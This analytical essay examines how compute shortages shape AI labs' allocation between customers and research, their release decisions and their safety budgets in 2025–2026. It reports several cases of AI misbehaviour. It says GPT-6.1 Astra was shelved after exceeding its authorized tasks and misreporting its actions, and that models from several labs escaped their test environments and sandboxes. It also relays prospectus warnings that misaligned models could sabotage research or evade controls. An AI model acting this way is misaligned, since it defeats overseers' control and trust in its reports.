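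Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its total compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. Including the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise inference's share to about 60 per cent.

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost under $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion.

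Most of the growth in compute spending also seems to have gone to research. Quarterly figures that Parekh took from the prospectus imply a compute bill of about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so the bill nearly quadrupled in a year. By Kahn's figures, the cost of serving customers rose by only 135 per cent. If that cost is mostly compute, the share of the compute bill spent on serving customers fell by more than a third.

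OpenAI's larger inference share may reflect its roughly one billion users, many of whom pay nothing. The comparison is loose, though, because it uses a full year for one company and the following half-year for the other. Spending can also differ from how a lab divides its chips. A lab that does its research on cheap long-term contracts and serves customers from expensive short-term ones will have a larger share of its chips in research than its share of spending on research.

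Anthropic's compute bill then rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than the total for the first half. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. Sacra notes that this ratio is not a profit margin on serving customers, because the bill includes research.

### How labs ration customers

Anthropic's compute shortage in the spring of 2026 began with a surge in demand. Epoch AI noted at the time that the company's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 70 per cent between the first quarter and the second.

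The company's documented response was to limit subscribers' use, partly by counting use in the busiest hours more heavily against their allowances. This works like a higher price at peak times, but it uses up allowances faster instead of charging customers more money. A lab needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, so moving a task from a busy morning to a quieter evening frees a chip when chips are scarce, and the customer still gets the work done.

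Anthropic was spending most of its compute budget on research that half-year, so it could presumably have served more customers by cutting research. It earned, on average, more than five dollars for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. But the subscribers who hit their limits had already paid a flat monthly fee, currently $20 for the basic plan and $100 or $200 for plans with larger allowances. Letting them do twice as much would have used more chips without bringing in more money that month, unless they paid for use beyond their plan. Turning away customers who pay by usage would have lost Anthropic sales immediately. Limiting subscribers therefore fits the principle of equal value at the margin, at least if few of them cancelled.

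A lab can also manage demand through prices instead of limits. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens of output from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1, so customers have a strong reason not to use the largest model for easy work. It also discounts jobs that can wait, so it can run them when chips are idle. A general price increase would clear a shortage more directly, but customers might move to a competitor and stay there. Anthropic's prices fell between the second and third quarters, even though it was paying extra for short-term compute.

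A lab can also use less computation per answer by letting the model reason for fewer steps or by sending easy questions to a smaller model. Customers may not notice the change on simple requests, but answers to hard ones get worse. Because this change is less visible than a usage limit, a business that has built a product on the model may find that the product has stopped working and not know why.

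Labs can hold back or withdraw features that use a lot of compute. OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, is the clearest reported case. Semafor's columnist thinks compute shortages may be good for innovation because they force companies to focus. This is plausible for a weak product, since a company can tell from usage figures whether people want it, but less convincing for research, where nobody knows beforehand which experiments matter. Labs also release some features to paying customers first. In September 2026, Anthropic combined its chat and agent products for Pro and Max subscribers before other users, though companies also launch products gradually to catch faults.

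When capacity is short, a lab has an obvious reason to serve its largest clients first, because disappointing them puts the most revenue at risk. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, roughly $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, about $230 each. Five customers accounted for a quarter of revenue in the first nine months.

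### An invented example

Suppose a lab has one million H100-equivalents. Customers use 400,000, experiments 300,000, a final training run 150,000, data generation 100,000 and the lab's own staff 50,000. Customer demand then doubles, so serving everyone would take 800,000. New capacity is six months away, and the lab can't rent any more before then. Over those six months, every 100,000 H100-equivalents serving customers earn $2 billion on average, so meeting all the demand would bring in $16 billion.

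| Choice | Result for customers | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone from research capacity | All demand met | Two-thirds of its research and internal compute |
| Apply the same limits to everyone | Each gets half of what they want | $8 billion of revenue |
| Serve large clients first | Large clients get everything, others a fifth | $5.6 billion of revenue, and many small customers' goodwill |
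| Double prices | Half of demand disappears | Half its potential usage, perhaps permanently |
| Halve the computation per answer | Everyone gets an answer | Quality, especially on hard problems |
| Delay a feature that needs 100,000 | The rest get 57% of what they want instead of 50% | The feature's revenue and any lead over competitors |

Research keeps its 600,000 in every row except the first. In the third row, large clients want 300,000 of the 800,000 and pay $3 billion per 100,000, while everyone else pays $1.4 billion per 100,000. If doubling prices halves demand, as assumed here, the lab still earns $16 billion from half the usage. In the short run, doubling prices is much better for the lab than limiting usage, and the lab would decide against it only because it expected to lose customers later.

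If the lab serves everyone and the final training run keeps its 150,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power left for experiments, data generation and staff falls from 450,000 to 50,000, a larger cut than the two-thirds for research as a whole. The new model would arrive on time, but the lab would have done little to prepare for the next one. The lab could instead stop the run, save its progress and resume six months later, but the model would then reach customers late. Experiments are easier to cut because many are small and researchers can postpone them. The damage also takes longer to appear, so the lab may be tempted to cut too many.

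The best choice is probably a mixture. Suppose the lab keeps its prices, applies the same limits to everyone and has to decide how much capacity to take from research. It expects halving research compute for six months to cost $6 billion in later profits, and it assumes that returns are logarithmic, which Amodei believes is roughly true. The value of x hundred thousand H100-equivalents in research is then a × ln(x), with a = 6/ln 2, or about 8.7, in billions of dollars. The last 100,000 are worth roughly a/x, which is about $1.4 billion at x = 6. They would earn $2 billion from customers, so the lab should move some capacity from research to customers. The two values are equal when x = a/2, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents, so the lab should serve customers with the other 570,000 and leave 29 per cent of demand unmet.

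That answer depends heavily on the $6 billion, which is a guess. If halving research would cost only $4 billion, the lab should cut research to about 290,000. If it would cost more than $8.3 billion, the lab should move nothing. Reasonable people inside a lab could easily disagree about the value of research by a factor of two, which is enough to decide whether the lab gives up half its research compute or none of it.

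### Cheaper inference

If the lab in the example learned to produce the same answers with half the computation, it could end its shortage without taking computing power from research. Engineering work that makes models more efficient to serve can be as valuable as a new data centre, and it doesn't require a grid connection. More efficient inference also helps research, because reinforcement learning, data generation and internal agents all involve running models.

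The chips that a more efficient model frees for research may not stay free, because lower costs let the lab cut its prices and customers then ask for more. If the computation per answer and the price both halve, and demand has elasticity ε (a 1 per cent price cut raises usage by about ε per cent), the number of chips needed to serve customers changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). A lab that served them with 400,000 H100-equivalents would then need about 280,000 if ε is 0.5, 400,000 if ε is 1, and about 570,000 if ε is 1.5. In the last case the more efficient model leaves fewer chips for research, although the lab also earns more and can order more capacity for later years.

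Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh's reading of the prospectus. Its total compute bill still quadrupled over the year to that quarter. Agents are one reason to expect demand to keep growing when prices fall. One agent may call a model many times to read files, edit them and test the result, so customers can use far more compute even if their number doesn't grow.

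### Agents inside the lab

Labs also run agents for their own work, sometimes on unreleased models, which can leave fewer chips for customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the output price of Fable 5.1, those tokens would have cost an outside customer about $10,500. Anthropic spent that much on compute every eight or nine seconds that quarter. If a thousand employees each ran a project of that size every day, the tokens would be worth nearly $1 billion a quarter at the same price, or a tenth of the company's compute bill, though the chips used to produce them should cost much less.

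The right price for a lab to charge its own staff for computing power depends on whether customers are waiting for it. Running an employee's agent costs the lab little more than electricity when chips are idle, but during a shortage it costs whatever the lab could have earned by selling the capacity. Staff who pay nothing for tokens will probably use too many during a shortage, so a lab that limits its customers' use should consider limiting its employees' use too.

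Agents may change how a lab divides its computing power more through the experiments they start than through the tokens they use. An agent that uses $100 of tokens to write code for a training experiment may then need $100,000 of chip time to run it. If agents produce good ideas faster than the lab can test them, an additional chip becomes more valuable for experiments than for serving customers, and the lab should shift capacity accordingly. Agents could also reduce the need for chips by writing faster code or stopping bad experiments early. Which effect is larger probably depends on the research, since finding out whether a training method works on large models takes far more compute than checking a change to a web application.

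Anthropic has commercial reasons to give research more chips if its agents do it well, since its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on AI that improves AI. Rijo reports that by November the company was telling investors it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Customers would then compete for chips with agents whose work might be worth more to Anthropic than what the customers pay. But the company can't leave customers short of chips for long, because their payments cover much of the rent on the chips those agents use.

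## How scarcity affects release decisions

Running a large new model for customers takes a lot of chips. During a shortage, a lab can get them only by taking them from research or from customers of its older models, so it may delay the new model or sell it to only a few customers. Labs also hold models back because of safety problems, because officials object, or because another date would suit the business better. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, because in every case they see a finished model that most people can't use.

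### Telling the reasons apart

A general release makes a model available to all customers, rather than only to selected partners or the lab's own staff. It requires enough chips, safeguards the lab is satisfied with, freedom from government restrictions and a commercial reason to go ahead. The last of these conditions to be met sets the date. If the chips will be ready in June and the safeguards in August, extra chips in April would not bring the release forward. Showing that a lab had a shortage is therefore not enough to show that the shortage delayed a release. Better evidence comes from who gets access first and what changes just before the general release.

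| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Outages and usage limits on older models; access widens as new capacity arrives | The lab picks users by what they will do with the model, not by what they will pay |
| Safety or misuse | Poor results on named tests; release follows a specific fix | The lab releases the model with the problem unsolved |
| Government pressure | A letter, a licence requirement or a request from officials; access returns when they relent | The restriction began before officials took an interest |
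| Commercial timing | Launches cluster around rivals' launches, fundraising or a share sale | The delay costs sales just when the lab most needs them |

Labs' own explanations for withholding a model are fairly weak evidence. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, while admitting to a chip shortage worries customers and investors. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by warning about them. Competitors have the opposite incentive, to attribute a rival's decision to a chip shortage.

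The export order of June 2026 is the easiest case to classify, because customers lost access to Mythos and Fable when the government issued it, and Anthropic was free to sell both again once the government withdrew it.

A shortage of chips is a plausible reason to restrict a very large model. Suppose a lab's customers use 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a new model needs five times as much computation as the old one for the same task. If a tenth of the customers' work moves to the new model, the lab needs 420,000 H100-equivalents. If it has only 12,000 beyond the 300,000 already in use, it can let only 1 per cent of the work move. A lab in that position might offer the model to only a few partners even if the model were safe.

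### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, as The Decoder reported, limited it at first to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It cited security as the reason. Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first and fix what they found.

OpenAI suggested another possible reason to its investors, a lack of compute. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that on 8 April OpenAI sent some of them a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI forecast that Anthropic would have three to four gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and seven to eight by the end of 2027, while OpenAI planned to have 30 by 2030. "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI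 wrote. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the memo, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, adds that OpenAI cited an outside analyst, Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a lack of compute may have influenced the decision to limit Mythos.

OpenAI had good reasons to promote this explanation. Its spending on data centres had drawn criticism, and a rival's shortage of chips made that spending look wise. Quartz (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards share listings. Two days before the memo, Anthropic had disclosed that its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. Within a week of the memo, the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's own backers doubted its $852 billion valuation (republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, 2026).

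When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic did not address the claim directly but pointed to an earlier statement from its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". That response does not settle whether OpenAI was right, because a company that preferred not to discuss its capacity would have given it either way.

OpenAI was right that Anthropic was short of compute. Claude had outages, subscribers were hitting their usage limits, and in May Anthropic rented a whole data centre from a competitor. It is much less clear that the shortage was why Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. A lab with a safe model and too few chips would normally sell the model to whoever paid most, or set a very high price. Anthropic has set high prices for other large models. For example, it charges two and a half times as much for output from Fable 5.1 as from Opus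 5.5. With Mythos, it instead chose users for defensive work, which fits a concern about misuse better than a shortage of compute.

The June export order also makes the security reason more credible, since American officials evidently thought Mythos could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's own warnings may have influenced them, so the order isn't fully independent evidence, but officials had no reason to protect the company from embarrassment about its chips.

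The best test would be whether Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone soon after it got more capacity, but the evidence is thin. In August, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布*, a summary on a Chinese business site, cited Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that an Anthropic model called "Metis" had finished training in February and was still unreleased. If "Metis" is a garbled "Mythos", the model was still not generally available three months after Anthropic rented Colossus 1, and a shortage of chips in April can't fully explain the delay. But "Metis" could equally be a different model.

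Security was probably the binding constraint on releasing Mythos in April. Doubling Anthropic's supply of chips would not have made the model less able to help attackers. If the safeguards had been perfect, Anthropic could probably have sold Mythos in small quantities at a high price, as labs do with other expensive models. The chip shortage may well have made it easier to withhold the model, since Anthropic could not have served it widely anyway and so gave up less revenue.

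OpenAI's larger prediction, that the shortage would hold Anthropic back, looked wrong at first. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's had just passed $40 billion. The prediction looked better in the autumn, when Anthropic paid heavily for short-term compute and its growth slowed, although a strong new model from OpenAI contributed at least as much to the slowdown as the shortage did.

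### The short sales window

Dean Ball argued against the June export order on the grounds that a lab has only a few months to earn back much of a model's training cost. In the passage Willison quotes, he adds that profit margins shrink once competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of the most profitable period. The same argument applies to delays that labs choose.

A lab has already spent the training cost by the time it chooses a release date, so that cost should not affect the decision. By waiting, the lab loses the extra profit the new model would have brought in beyond what customers would have spent on its older models. Training costs still matter to investors, who will be slower to fund the next model if this one never earns back its cost.

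The cost of delaying a release depends on whether competitors need the released model to catch up. Suppose a new model would add $300 million a week to a lab's profit until a competitor matches it, and the competitor will launch its own model in twelve weeks whatever the lab does. A three-week delay then costs $900 million, a quarter of the total. But suppose the competitor can only catch up by spending twelve weeks studying the new model or training on its outputs. The lab then gets twelve weeks of extra profit whenever it releases, and a delay mostly postpones that profit. The largest labs train on their own schedules, so Ball's argument is strongest for competition among them. It is weaker for competition from smaller labs that rely on distillation, because they can't start until the leader releases a model.

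The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly customers can switch. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and about two weeks later it accounted for 13 per cent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable, according to a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, though, and some investors told Reuters that large companies take much longer to change suppliers. They also expected the labs to keep overtaking one another as each released new models, which is roughly Ball's point.

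Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Within a week, three sources told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter Astra before Anthropic's planned share sale. Some potential investors had begun to question Anthropic's lead with business customers, and rising interest rates had made investors more impatient for profits. People inside the company were debating how much to spend on new models when they also wanted to strengthen its finances.

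This looks inconsistent but isn't necessarily hypocritical. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he could also believe that Anthropic would lose customers if it slowed down alone. One of the sources said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, and considering a launch doesn't mean rushing it. The report is still good evidence that commercial timing affects the company's release decisions. It also shows why a promise to slow down along with everyone else means much less when nobody else has slowed down.

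OpenAI had less reason to hurry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on the day Amodei's essay came out that the company would not go public in 2026, and said that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to list.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within the tasks it was authorized to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

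The evidence for a safety reason is stronger here than it was for Mythos. OpenAI named the tests and made the embarrassing admission that the newer product deceives people more than the old one. A compute shortage is an unlikely explanation because OpenAI had just launched two other models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI was also trying to raise $30 billion at the time, and another impressive launch could have helped.

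OpenAI probably lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than a lab that was behind would have. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and still winning customers. In Ball's terms, OpenAI was still in its profitable months with one model and gave up the chance to extend them with another. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improved Astra.

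The problems also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back, which might have been enough by itself. A company that gives an agent access to its email and files does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had political reasons for care too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch over a safety problem that also threatens its customers and reputation. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that served its customers well and was dangerous mainly to other people.

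### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, so the delay affects a model that does not yet exist, whereas the pause affects models that Anthropic has already trained. The two decisions have different causes and consequences, although Johnson's article treats them as a single six-week delay to the latest model.

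Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei writes that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend, and better protection against model theft. He adds that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

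Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would give up half its lead. The model may arrive less than six weeks late, though, because researchers can use the chips for experiments in the meantime, and a better-designed training run might make up some of the time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

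The release pause costs Anthropic money sooner than the pretraining delay does. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, were not good enough for more capable models, so it put off some launches until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports the pause separately from the pretraining delay and gives no end date for it. Customers can still buy existing models, but Anthropic loses whatever extra they would have spent on better ones.

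This is a stronger example of a lab resisting commercial pressure than GPT-6.1 Astra. Most customers would be happy with a model that had weak misuse classifiers, and some would prefer it, because classifiers also block legitimate requests. The people harmed would mostly be victims of someone else's misuse. A lab that gives up sales to protect them is sacrificing revenue for safety, unlike a lab that avoids releasing a product its customers would dislike.

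Other motives are still possible. Another government order like the one in June would have hurt Anthropic badly, and a Democratic majority that had promised to regulate AI had just won the House. The announcement also came eleven days after the share listing, when the company already had its money and bad news would do less harm. A chip shortage seems less likely than it would have been in April. Anthropic had decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s. The H200 is an older chip, but a lab desperate for capacity would probably have kept them.

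### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has usually been reluctant to promise that it will slow down on its own. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. In a critical summary of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz read it as taking the same position on everything except outside evaluators. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

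Anthropic's prospectus describes the risks of AI more bluntly than what the company would give up to reduce them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned systems could do harm at scale without human involvement. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the prospectus commits the company to analysing each model for abilities that would help cyberattackers, a task assigned to a team. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use.

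Anthropic made the November decisions without waiting for anyone else, which goes further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus would suggest. The decisions still fit the case-by-case process, because Anthropic decided that a particular model and set of safeguards weren't good enough yet, without agreeing to stay slower than its competitors indefinitely. A company also has a legal reason to promise less in a prospectus than it intends to do, since shareholders can sue over a broken promise. In his November essay, Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

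Competitors have not stopped in the meantime. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models' abilities. Johnson took the essay to mean that Anthropic would not hold back alone while others overtook it. January will be a better test than November, because extending the delay would give up more of Anthropic's lead and rivals may have newer products to sell by then.

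In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious. The events of 2026 seem to support this view. Anthropic limited Mythos when it could not have served it widely anyway, withdrew Mythos and Fable in June because of a government order, considered a launch to answer a competitor in September, and accepted real costs in November.

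Sharma, who advises on AI standards, asks whether a company could afford to delay a launch if its safety team insisted. He suggests that before every launch, finance chiefs work out the effect of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue. Anthropic's compute commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $17.4 billion per 90 days, only slightly more than its existing models brought in during the third quarter. With well over $200 billion available, it could easily pay its bills through such a delay, though it would give up its lead and some growth. OpenAI would find a delay harder, since it already spends far more than it earns and investors have been slow to fill its latest funding round.

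Release decisions depend on authority as well as money. Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly and can go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models make the added risk small, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve. Sharma thinks these safeguards have substance but wants to know what happens when the people involved disagree. The question is less urgent under a chief executive who favours caution, but his successor might be less cautious.

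### What withholding a model saves

A lab saves little money by keeping a finished model from customers. It has already paid for the training, and it still owes rent on its chips because most of its contracts run for years whether or not it uses the capacity. But it can use the chips that would have run the model for customers for something else.

Withholding a new model frees less computing capacity if customers fall back on an older one. Suppose the new model would have taken 150,000 H100-equivalents to serve. If the lab withholds it, half of the work moves to an older model that needs a third as much computation, and the rest goes to competitors or isn't done. The older model then takes 25,000 H100-equivalents, so withholding the new one frees 125,000.

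The lab can move the freed chips to research. If it had 600,000 H100-equivalents there, it now has 725,000, an increase of about a fifth. If returns to compute are logarithmic, as Amodei assumes, this brings about 27 per cent of the benefit of doubling its research compute. The lab can also run the new model on those chips to write code, generate training data and carry out experiments. Pausing releases can therefore speed up the next model while making the company look more cautious.

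Withholding a model frees compute for research at once, but it also reduces revenue. A lab that earns less this year can commit less money to chips for later years and may raise less from investors, though a smaller chip order may not matter for a year or two. A long pause in releases could therefore speed a lab up at first and slow it down later, unless its internal models improve enough to make up for the lost sales.

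Anthropic has also put some limits on internal use. It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its capabilities researchers would be without the newest model for about 12 per cent of the time, though they could keep using the previous one. The limit is modest, but without one, withholding a model from the public does not keep it out of capabilities research.

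### Internal and public models

Long waits between training and release leave the public using older models than the lab's staff use. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every four months and releases each one two months later. Half the time the public has the lab's best model, and half the time it has the one finished four months earlier, so the average gap is two months. If the wait grows to six months, so does the average gap. The difference in ability grows even faster if the lab uses its unreleased models to speed up research.

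Dylan Patel argued in August that this gap was widening. In his view, labs had slowed their releases and added classifiers strict enough to make their models much less useful, in order to reassure regulators, while still using their latest models to improve the next ones. He attributed this more to politics than to chip supply. He cited the wait for OpenAI's next model, but GPT-6 Astra came out about two weeks later. The later release pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are better examples, although both companies cited safety, not regulators.

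He also thought that a wider gap would make it harder for open models to catch up, which seems right because developers can't distil from a model they can't use. A lab that withholds its best model loses sales but protects its lead, so commercial pressure doesn't always favour release. If the model is valuable enough for the lab's own research, keeping it private could even be more profitable.

Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, as long as nobody steals it, but does much less to reduce the dangers inside the lab. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company says a misaligned model could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models, or escape its controls. It also says its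 ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their aims. More internal use increases these risks, so moving chips from customers to research could reduce misuse outside the lab while raising the chance of an accident inside it.

Rules that apply only when a lab sells a model would not cover most of this. Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. In November, Amodei asked for a federal law that would also require labs to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.

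## How scarcity affects spending on safety

A lab's safety budget is the computing power, staff and time it gives to making its models safe. The lab could use the same chips to serve customers or train a better model, and many of the same staff could do that work too. In a shortage, the lab gives up more when it assigns chips to safety, because it could use each of them more profitably elsewhere.

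### What a safety budget contains

Safety researchers need chips to run experiments, test new models and study how they behave. Other staff investigate incidents, protect models from theft and build the safeguards that customers encounter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safety measures by the stage at which they apply. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. It tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors what the model does. Released models also need protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

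Testing can be expensive even when it uses little computing power. Suppose a training run occupies 200,000 H100-equivalents that rent for $2 an hour each. Stopping the run for a day to examine the model costs $9.6 million if the lab can't use the chips for anything else. Such stops may become more common. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

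Misuse classifiers cost more to run as usage of a model grows. When chips are short, a lab can postpone a research project, but postponing screening would leave the model unprotected.

A lab's spending on safety is hard to measure because some safety work serves other purposes too. Training an agent to stay within its instructions makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. Better security keeps a model away from criminals and protects the company's most valuable property. If 5 per cent of a lab's research compute goes to work that only improves safety and another 15 per cent to work that improves both safety and capability, the lab could honestly report either 5 or 20 per cent.

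Work that only improves safety is the easiest to cut in a shortage. Much of its benefit goes to people who aren't customers, so a lab that gave each chip to its most profitable use would leave few for safety. To protect safety work, the lab's leaders have to set chips aside and defend that decision whenever a product team runs short of them.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which did this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,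 agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that month that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this, but the report is consistent with what Leike said under his own name.

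The pledge was also less generous than it sounded. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is about 21,000. If OpenAI had kept that many chips on the problem, they would have made up 5 per cent of its computing power at the end of 2024 and little more than 1 per cent a year later. The pledge may have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, or smaller if the company meant to spread one year's worth over four. A pledge of a share of each year's compute would have grown with the company, but it would also have cost much more.

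### Safety spending in 2026

Anthropic has published one of the few estimates of how much compute a lab gives to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July. Research driven by AI took about 12 per cent. Both figures are the company's own estimates for a single week, and the safety figure depends on how it classified work that serves two purposes.

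Research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending, so safety's 6 per cent of research is about 4 per cent of the total, or roughly $400 million a quarter at the third quarter's rate. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. That could be true of its staff, since some safety research needs more people than chips, but it is a generous way to describe 4 per cent of its compute. Because the share is so small, a compute shortage is also a poor excuse for neglecting safety research. Anthropic could double the share by moving 4 per cent of its chips, and halving it would free only 2 per cent for customers.

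*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved indefinitely in the preceding months. The company is also replacing outside software with its own code to make its models harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

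The salaries are a minor expense. Even at $1 million each, paying 100 people for a year would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on compute each day in the third quarter. The company is mainly giving up the work they would have done on new models, which makes the transfer a more convincing sign that it cares about safety than a donation of the same amount. But security work would be worth a lot to Anthropic even if it cared only about profit. The new safety staff will also need chips, so it would help to know whether the 6 per cent has risen since July.

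*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company planned to secure its research systems, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work.

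On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports that. But the August pause lasted at most 16 days before a major launch, so it is unclear how much the pause slowed OpenAI.

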